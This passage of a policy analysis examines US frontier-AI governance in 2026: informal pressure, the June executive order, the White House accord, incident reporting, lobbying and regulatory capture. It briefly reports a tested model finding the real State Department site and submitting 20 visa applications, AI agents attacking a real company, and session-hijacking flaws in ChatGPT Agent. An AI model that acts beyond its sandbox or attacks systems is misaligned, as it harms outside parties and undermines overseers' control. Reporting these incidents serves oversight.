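Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling caution from favouritism. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and Hegseth greeted the June order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic. Both facts suggest a grudge, but they are also consistent with officials having found a problem in one model and not yet in others. Even a fair decision looks suspect unless outsiders have a published standard they can use to compare Anthropic's treatment with OpenAI's.

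Officials need some secrecy, because publishing the details of a jailbreak would help attackers use it, and a threshold for cyberattacks could show a foreign developer what to aim for. But Commerce could have kept the jailbreak confidential and still published the general test, the evidence it required and the steps for getting an order lifted. CAISI was already testing models by agreement with the developers but, as Hoefer points out, no rule connected the results of such tests to particular restrictions.

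When the order ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute requires such approval for American users.

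## Requests and pledges without legal force

Commerce dropped its export order against Anthropic on 30 June. A few days earlier, OpenAI had, at officials' request, limited its newest model to customers the administration approved. Since then, the federal government has influenced frontier developers mainly through requests and promises, which need no statute.

Informal pressure, or jawboning, is a request that has no legal force but comes from officials with other powers over the company. Self-regulation means companies write and enforce their own rules, separately or through a shared industry body. Informal pressure, self-regulation and voluntary commitments differ in who writes the rule and what a company risks by refusing.

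| | Who writes the rule | What happens to a company that refuses | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal pressure | Officials, often without putting it on paper | No legal penalty, but officials may use their other powers against it | Limits on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Voluntary commitment | The company, usually after talks with officials | Bad publicity; perhaps a lawsuit for deception if it signs and then breaks its word | The White House accord of September |
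| Self-regulation | The companies or their industry body | Whatever the companies have agreed, from nothing to expulsion | Safety frameworks |

One arrangement can combine all of these. An executive who signs a pledge at the White House makes a voluntary commitment, but may sign because they worry about what would happen otherwise.

### The executive order of 2 June

Most of Trump's June order is about defending computer networks, including help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that need AI tools to protect themselves. In Section 3, which deals with new models, Trump gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, and to design a voluntary framework for the developers of the most capable ones. The deadline was 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

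The director of the NSA uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the White House and other agencies. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The text the White House published gives no threshold.

Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary developer, wants to give a new model to 20 banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027 and to the public a month later. It can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, Larkmoor can give officials access from 30 January, under rules that protect its trade secrets, and can work with those officials to choose the banks and hospitals. The government's 30 days end when these "trusted partners" get the model, not at the public launch. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so the whole process could take much longer than 30 days.

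An earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The final text also gave the commerce secretary a consulting role, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, described the order as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May.

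Trump also specified that nothing in Section 3 of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This clause limits only that section. Elsewhere in the order, he preserved every power that agencies already had by law and stated that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. Lutnick could therefore restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the text, and Anthropic could not have relied on the clause to stop him.

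Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Lawyers were more wary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications", and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that developers consider building the 30 days into their launch schedules. If the other large developers take that advice, a company that skips the review will stand out to officials, who will want to know why.

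### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department had already been testing models by agreement for almost two years. In August 2024 the office that later became CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to major new models before and after release.

These tests have found faults. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI and OpenAI didn't need legal powers for this because both wanted the flaws fixed.

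CAISI's agreements and the NSA's test overlap, and a developer can take part in both. CAISI can examine dangers other than hacking, such as help with biological weapons, under terms each developer has signed. The NSA's test covers only cyber capabilities, but it can lead to an official label for a model. Under the June order, CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises on the test and the framework but does not run them. The framework's most visible product so far is the "trusted partner" programme, and the companies that wanted to join it were confused about how it worked.

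Neither CAISI nor the NSA can forbid a launch under these arrangements, but their findings can reach officials who have other ways to put pressure on a developer. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes officials asking CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. If the story is right, a developer that lets technical staff examine its model may also be informing the people who decide how much pressure to apply.

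### GPT-5.6 Sol and the July access decisions

In late June, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, all approved by the government. The framework was not due for roughly another five weeks. Unless the agencies had finished it very early, officials were approving customers before anyone had settled the procedure for choosing them.

CNBC reported in July that officials were choosing who could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official denied the report. OpenAI's announcement is better evidence because the company made it publicly and risked annoying the administration. But OpenAI had some reason to stress the government's role, since customers who had to wait would then blame Washington.

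The denial describes the law accurately, since no statute lets the White House approve an American company's American customers. But it fits poorly with the June order, in which Trump invited developers to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". A developer that accepts agrees to share the decision about who gets the model first. A company is free to decline, as the official could point out, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut off a rival's models.

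Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the arrangement. There is a good case against it even if GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. Congress never voted on the policy, and a business left off the list had no published rule to consult and no written refusal to challenge. A staged release can be sensible, and Anthropic had staged the release of Mythos in April, choosing the partners itself. But in June the people choosing also controlled export licences and government contracts, so a bank hoping for access had a reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

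### When a request becomes an order

American courts have dealt with this problem mostly in cases about speech. In the 1950s and early 1960s, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for the young. It could not ban books, but it thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Local police visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the books. In 1963 the Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* that this was censorship, because people do not lightly disregard thinly veiled threats from public officers.

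The court returned to the subject in 2024, in a case about a New York financial regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. The justices ruled unanimously that officials may persuade companies but may not coerce them into punishing someone's speech. They considered the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

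Officials had power over OpenAI, and had just shown it by cutting off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. The other three points depend on private conversations. OpenAI did not publicly claim that anyone had threatened it, although its remark that such a process should not become the long-term default suggests reluctance. On this evidence, a judge could not call the request an order. Courts also have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as protected speech.

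A customer without access would have a harder case to prove than OpenAI would. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that social media users could not sue federal officials over the removal of their posts because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were responsible. A business excluded from GPT-5.6 Sol would have to prove that OpenAI would otherwise have let it in, and OpenAI and the government hold the documents that could prove it.

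Outside court, a company's response to a request depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. Suppose that limiting a launch for a month would cost a developer $100 million, and that an order to shut the model down would cost it $2 billion. The developer should agree if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of such an order by more than five percentage points. This holds even if nobody mentioned the order, and even if a court would eventually overturn it, because the losses would come first. The official may sincerely believe the request was voluntary while the company believes it had no choice.

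A request is harmless in this respect if the company would have agreed to it even from someone with no power over the company. OpenAI would probably have accepted CAISI's advice about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent from any competent researcher, but it would have been much less likely to let an outside researcher approve its customers.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The administration's next step was a public pledge. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the main AI companies at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published the text on social media that day under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Later statements name SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which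 run much of the industry's cloud computing, did not sign.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a plan in four points, which come down to the following.

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from breaking into other computer systems.
2. An internal team with enough authority to make those controls work.
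3. Assessment by an outside auditor.
4. A committee of independent board members that reviews reports on the company's progress.

The reports therefore go to the company's own directors. A board committee can question and dismiss executives, so it is a forum in Bovens' sense, but it answers to the company's owners. Duball mentions no duty to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government.

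Nobody announced a penalty for breaking the pledge. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, "almost like a constitution". He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misuse AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices and has often pursued companies that broke their published privacy promises. The FTC or a state attorney general could try the same with a developer that advertised an independent audit and never had one, though such a claim needs a promise specific enough to show that the company broke it. California's case against OpenAI already relies on the company's public assurances.

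On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates for carrying out their promises. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee should have met. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

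The wording varies in strength. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have missed a clear deadline, but in the statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so they may have little to audit against at first. The standards are "internal", which leaves each company to write its own.

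### Is the pledge worth having?

Londono (2026) responded on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Londono considered the joint commitment in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

There are solid reasons to begin with voluntary pledges. Six rivals agreed on the same four points in one afternoon, while Congress had made no progress for months. Companies can also revise a pledge as quickly as their models change. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier congressional report on AI, and a detailed statute could become outdated too. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the accord as only a start.

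Trump also argued that outsiders would struggle to "get into these models" because they are so complex. This is the weakest argument for the accord, because METR's investigators reconstructed what hundreds of OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face, and Trump's own June order depends on the NSA being able to assess models. The main obstacles for outsiders are a lack of access and staff, and a government can provide both.

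Critics doubt that promises can change what companies do under competition. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

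The four points cover how a company supervises its models, but they do not set a level of danger at which it must stop training or postpone a release. This is the main gap, as Pascal's point about the race indicates, because competition pushes hardest against stopping or delaying. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said after the meeting that ways to deal with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion.

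The audits can still be useful despite this criticism. Even a confidential report can make it harder for directors to claim later that they knew nothing, and it would be valuable evidence in a negligence case. The audits' value depends largely on whom the companies hire and how much those auditors may see. A developer could also make its promise enforceable by adding it to the framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow.

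### "Not optional"

Ten days after the signing, the administration began to speak as if it had a law. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. Officials processed none of the applications.

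The response came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders demanded that all AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. Gold (2026) described this in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

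*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which cites no statute and specifies no penalty. The closest the statement comes to a legal basis is a reference to a "memorandum of understanding" with the developers, presumably the September accord. That accord is voluntary, and its four points do not include reporting incidents to the government.

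Existing statutes only partly help the Force. A 2022 federal law on cyber incidents covers attacks on operators of critical infrastructure, not attacks by a company's own software. Defence contractors have to report some breaches, but that duty comes from their contracts. LawAI doubted that state laws covered a recent case in which AI agents attacked a real company.

The most promising legal basis is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. He could probably issue a similar order requiring companies to report incidents, and a company that ignored it would be breaking the law. For now, a company that ignored the Force would break no law but would be defying people who hold other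 powers, like any company that resists informal pressure.

The government's next steps also suggest that the duty was not yet real. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked Emil Michael to design a process for reporting incidents. The next day, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary recommendations for handling incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a deadline that would fall in February.

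The choice of Michael matters especially to Anthropic because he wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against the company and has tried to exclude it from government work. Under his process, Anthropic would report its worst mistakes to him.

The demand may also discourage the reports it is meant to produce. Anthropic came forward voluntarily, and the Force publicly called the model's actions "fraudulent" and said it expected the company to provide "remediation services" to those affected. A company that kept quiet would have faced no known penalty unless someone caught it. Aviation regulators address this problem by promising pilots some protection from punishment if they report their own errors quickly. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to handle if everyone shares a factual record, but developers will contribute to one more readily if they face worse consequences for hiding problems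 than for reporting them.

### A standards authority that exists only on paper

If six companies each write their own minimum standards, they may end up with six different sets. An auditor could then approve two developers for contradictory reasons. A planned industry standards authority would address this by writing one set of rules for every member.

The plan has made little progress. None of the five deadlines agreed on 3 December concerns such a body, and the accord gives nobody the power to fine or expel a signatory. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, but Duball wrote at about the same time that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

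An authority with no law behind it would face two problems. A member that disliked a ruling could leave, so the authority could be strict only about things that members already accepted. And competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. That risk would be fairly low for an agreement on how to test models, but could be higher for an agreement to delay the next generation. Congress could solve both problems by requiring membership and having a public agency supervise the authority's rules.

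### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

The accord is at least the third big set of promises from these companies. Seven of them made eight commitments to President Biden on 21 July 2023, the date given in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). These included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and giving outsiders a way to report flaws. Eight more companies joined that autumn, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

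In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

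A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the measures they were looking for. A company that scored zero may still have had good security and kept it secret, but the public has little reason to be confident in a promise that nobody can check.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made a more specific promise that each would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the text. The deadline had a visible effect, as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks and Google DeepMind updated its own around the time Wildeford wrote *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* from the Paris summit. Wildeford thought voluntary commitments were a better starting point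 than many people assume, but expected stronger measures to become necessary soon.

Some companies published nothing, and others did the minimum. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final version in August 2025, after releasing its next major model, Grok 4. Later that year, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The standard was demanding and didn't measure whether companies followed their frameworks, but the scores show that a company can easily keep a promise to publish a framework while publishing little of substance.

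Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety information about it some three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises on openness. Google said it was honouring them. The Seoul text does not say how soon after a release the information must appear, so neither side could prove its case.

The companies also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic made its pauses depend on what rivals do, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the signatories had agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly. Anthropic published its reasons, so it could weaken the promise and still claim to have followed the procedure.

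Like the Seoul promise, the Joint Commitment has a date and an action that outsiders can verify. Judging by the record on the Seoul promise, most of the six companies will probably have hired an auditor by 31 December or soon afterwards. Outsiders will find it harder to verify whether the companies' controls work, as with the 2023 promise about protecting weights, because the evidence will go to board committees that have no duty to share it.

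## How companies shape the rules that would bind them

The September accord was an unusually direct case of a company writing its own rules. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. A company can decline to sign a voluntary text it dislikes, as Microsoft and Amazon did, but it can't opt out of a statute, so it has more reason to influence a statute before it passes.

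### Instrumental and structural power

Instrumental power is the power a company gains by acting on officials. It lobbies them, donates to their campaigns, hires them when they leave office or sees its own people appointed. David Sacks, for example, is a venture capitalist who ran AI policy at the White House and still advises Trump. In the other direction, Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon.

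Structural power comes from the state's dependence on private companies for investment, jobs, growth and, in the case of AI, military advantage. The political scientist Charles Lindblom described how it works in a 1982 essay, "The Market as Prison". When a policy makes investment look less profitable, businesses invest less and the economy weakens, even if no business means to punish the government. Officials who expect this may drop the policy before any company lobbies against it.

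Rouhandeh (2026) writes in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that the Trump administration has bet its economic platform on the AI industry. That exposes the administration to this sort of pressure. A president in that position might regulate developers lightly even if they had no lobbyists.

Companies can also lobby by invoking their structural power, which comes from a state's dependence on their industry. In August 2024, OpenAI warned in a letter that California's proposed AI safety law, SB 1047, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state.

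### What counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In the classic account, "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and designed mainly for its benefit. Industries want things that only a state can give them, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors.

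His explanation is based on who has a reason to pay attention. Suppose a rule moves $200 million a year from 100 million consumers to four companies. Each consumer loses $2, which is too little to justify spending an afternoon fighting the rule. Each company gains $50 million, so it will readily spend a few million on lobbyists to keep the rule.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many lorries, and where railway journeys were long enough that lorries threatened the railways less. He also noted that the federal board regulating airlines had not admitted any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

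In Stigler's cases the industry wanted regulation. An industry can also use its influence to weaken rules or prevent them, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a demanding standard of proof for both forms in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone alleging capture has to identify what rule would have served the public, then show that the actual rule moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move.

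Lobbying alone therefore does not prove capture, and neither does a rule that companies like. Capture can also happen without much lobbying. When Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper, 15 mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics, many of whom depend on the industry for money or computing power.

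### The order that Trump put off

On 20 May 2026, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI the next afternoon. Trump canceled the signing hours before the ceremony.

*Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Sacks and Zuckerberg played a key role in lobbying Trump not to sign the AI executive order. Other reports also named Elon Musk, who publicly denied pressing for a delay, according to PYMNTS. The companies were divided, since OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026).

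The draft executive order was already mild. It asked developers to submit their most advanced models for review up to 90 days before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Particle.news' *Trump Postpones AI Executive Order After Tech Leaders Raise Concerns* (2026). The version Trump signed in private on 2 June cut the review to 30 days. A CNBC reporter quoted in Ehsan's *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (2026) called the order "slightly weaker" than expected.

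The shorter review period matters to a company that wants to release models quickly. A 90-day review would have taken up 60% of the five months between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, and a 30-day review 20%, though a company can do other work on a model while officials test it.

The timing is much better evidence that the calls caused the delay than that they caused the cut. Politico published the near-final draft on 22 May, the day after the cancelled ceremony. If that draft already had the shorter period, the callers gained little beyond a twelve-day delay.

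Even the delay has another possible explanation. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump himself told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. If he meant it, this was structural power, because he was protecting the companies for something the country wanted from them. Sacks and Zuckerberg may have needed only to remind him of a concern he already had.

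The outcome was also only a partial victory for the order's opponents. The administration had come to office promising to leave AI alone, and Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw even the 30-day version as a sharp change of direction. By September senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

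### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California went through a longer version of the same process. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later.

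| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Much the same, for large developers |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
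| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's documentation and reporting duties but dropped the requirements that could have stopped a release. It also greatly lowered the maximum penalties. For a model trained with $1 billion of computation, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

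In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This objection does not explain the changes in SB 53 very well, because that bill has the same computing threshold. Newsom opened the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he was considering the industry's importance to the state.

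After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and their June 2025 report stressed transparency and learning from evidence. Following that advice would have led to something like SB 53 even without lobbying. But an early draft of SB 53 also required annual audits from 2030, and lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote.

OpenAI's warning about an exodus has not come true so far. The company is still based in San Francisco, although it is subject to SB 53 and the state's attorney general is suing it. But SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, so the lack of an exodus is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to SB 1047.

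### One objection in the Senate

On 29 September 2026, the day the companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), which would make safety reviews of AI mandatory. Warner, a Democrat and the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

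Two weeks earlier, Republican John Kennedy had also sought unanimous consent for an AI bill and failed. His was the AI Emergency Button Act, popularly called a "kill switch" bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Bipartisan talks on a broader safety bill had stalled by then too. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even be able to introduce one before the November election.

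These failures are weak evidence of capture. Unanimous consent is meant for bills that nobody opposes, and a contested bill normally needs 60 votes. Cruz had championed the ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025, so he may simply have acted on a long-held view. However, the procedure favours a bill's opponents, because a company that wants to block the bill needs to find only one senator who agrees with it.

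### What companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 61% more than in the same months of 2025. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

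The whole AI lobbying market is much bigger. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) put Washington lobbyists' income from AI work in 2025 at almost $130 million, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) put the total for the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, up 36% from a year earlier. Both sources show rapid growth, but they must use different methods, because the second implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, more than the record the first reported for the end of that year.

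Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count is generous because it covers lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and includes anyone who reported working on these subjects even once.

All this is cheap for the companies. Anthropic alone spends more than $7.5 million an hour. A developer that wants more lobbyists can afford them, so the more important limits are probably how many officials will listen and what those officials want in return.

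More lobbying doesn't necessarily mean companies are getting their way, either. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, and a company facing that many bills will hire people to follow them. Some of Anthropic's lobbying was self-defence. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent nearly $2 million from April to June, the quarter of the export order, and listed export controls among its lobbying subjects.

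### AI money in the midterms

The companies and their backers spent far more on the November 2026 elections. AI developers, investors and executives gave over $180 million to the industry's political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

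Two networks with opposing aims dominated. Leading the Future favours light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Anthropic backs Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Anthropic's donation went to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not be used on elections, while Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

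The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is unclear whether Leading the Future gained a vote in Congress.

After that, the two networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most they spent on one was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

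Most of the Republicans that either AI super PAC network backed in the closest races lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The results are weaker evidence of the money's effect than this suggests. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and Republicans lost both with and without Public First's support. In Florida, Public First spent about $857,000 supporting Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent, who lost.

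White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses for the cryptocurrency and AI industries' side in the first twelve competitive races to be decided, but this total includes cryptocurrency money, which far exceeded the AI money in several races. White also explains that the industry will be able to claim a high success rate because super PACs give small amounts to candidates who are nearly certain to win. These contributions also earn some goodwill from future legislators.

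Political spending may influence legislators more through fear than through goodwill. Leading the Future started with about $100 million, enough for twelve campaigns the size of the one against Bores. Legislators can't predict whom it would target, so many more than twelve might hesitate to sponsor a strict bill. Election results would not show this effect. It would weaken if legislators concluded from the November elections that candidates could overcome the spending, or even use it against the opponent it supported.

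### Two opposite charges of capture

AI Now, the research institute that Myers West helps to lead, has long argued that the largest companies steer governments towards weak rules. Its case can be put in three premises:

1. The public would be better off with strong, binding rules for these companies.
2. The companies worked to prevent or weaken such rules.
3. Without their efforts, governments would have adopted stronger ones.

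Sacks turns the charge around. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His argument is closer to Stigler's:

1. Leading developers, Anthropic above all, are asking for regulation.
2. Regulation would burden their smaller competitors more than it burdens them.
3. The dangers are exaggerated, so the public would gain little in return.

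Whether a rule puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage depends on how it is written. If compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 10% for a startup that takes in $50 million. A revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt the startup from most of the duties, and a company just above the threshold would pay about 1%. Amodei pointed out in reply to Sacks that SB 53's main duties spare smaller companies. Sacks has a stronger case against a licence that developers of every size would need.

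One objection to both charges is that AI companies disagree about regulation. OpenAI reportedly wanted the May order and Zuckerberg did not. Anthropic and the investors behind Leading the Future funded opposite sides of the same election. This is consistent with Stigler's theory, in which lorry owners and railways also wanted opposite rules. But when companies disagree, some company will have asked for whatever the government does, so a company's approval of a rule is poor evidence of regulatory capture.

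Some developers have asked for binding rules, but this proves little about their motives. A company might do so because it fears a catastrophe, wants to handicap rivals, or expects regulation anyway and wants to choose the kind. It may have several of these motives at once. A rule can also benefit both the public and the company that sponsors it, as a food safety law may benefit both diners and a restaurant that already has a clean kitchen.

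Officials writing rules also need to talk to companies, which know the most about their own models. The risk is that officials hear only from companies, or only from those with direct access to the president.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

The two charges predict different things, so evidence could in principle separate them.

| Evidence | Would support AI Now's charge | Would support Sacks's charge |
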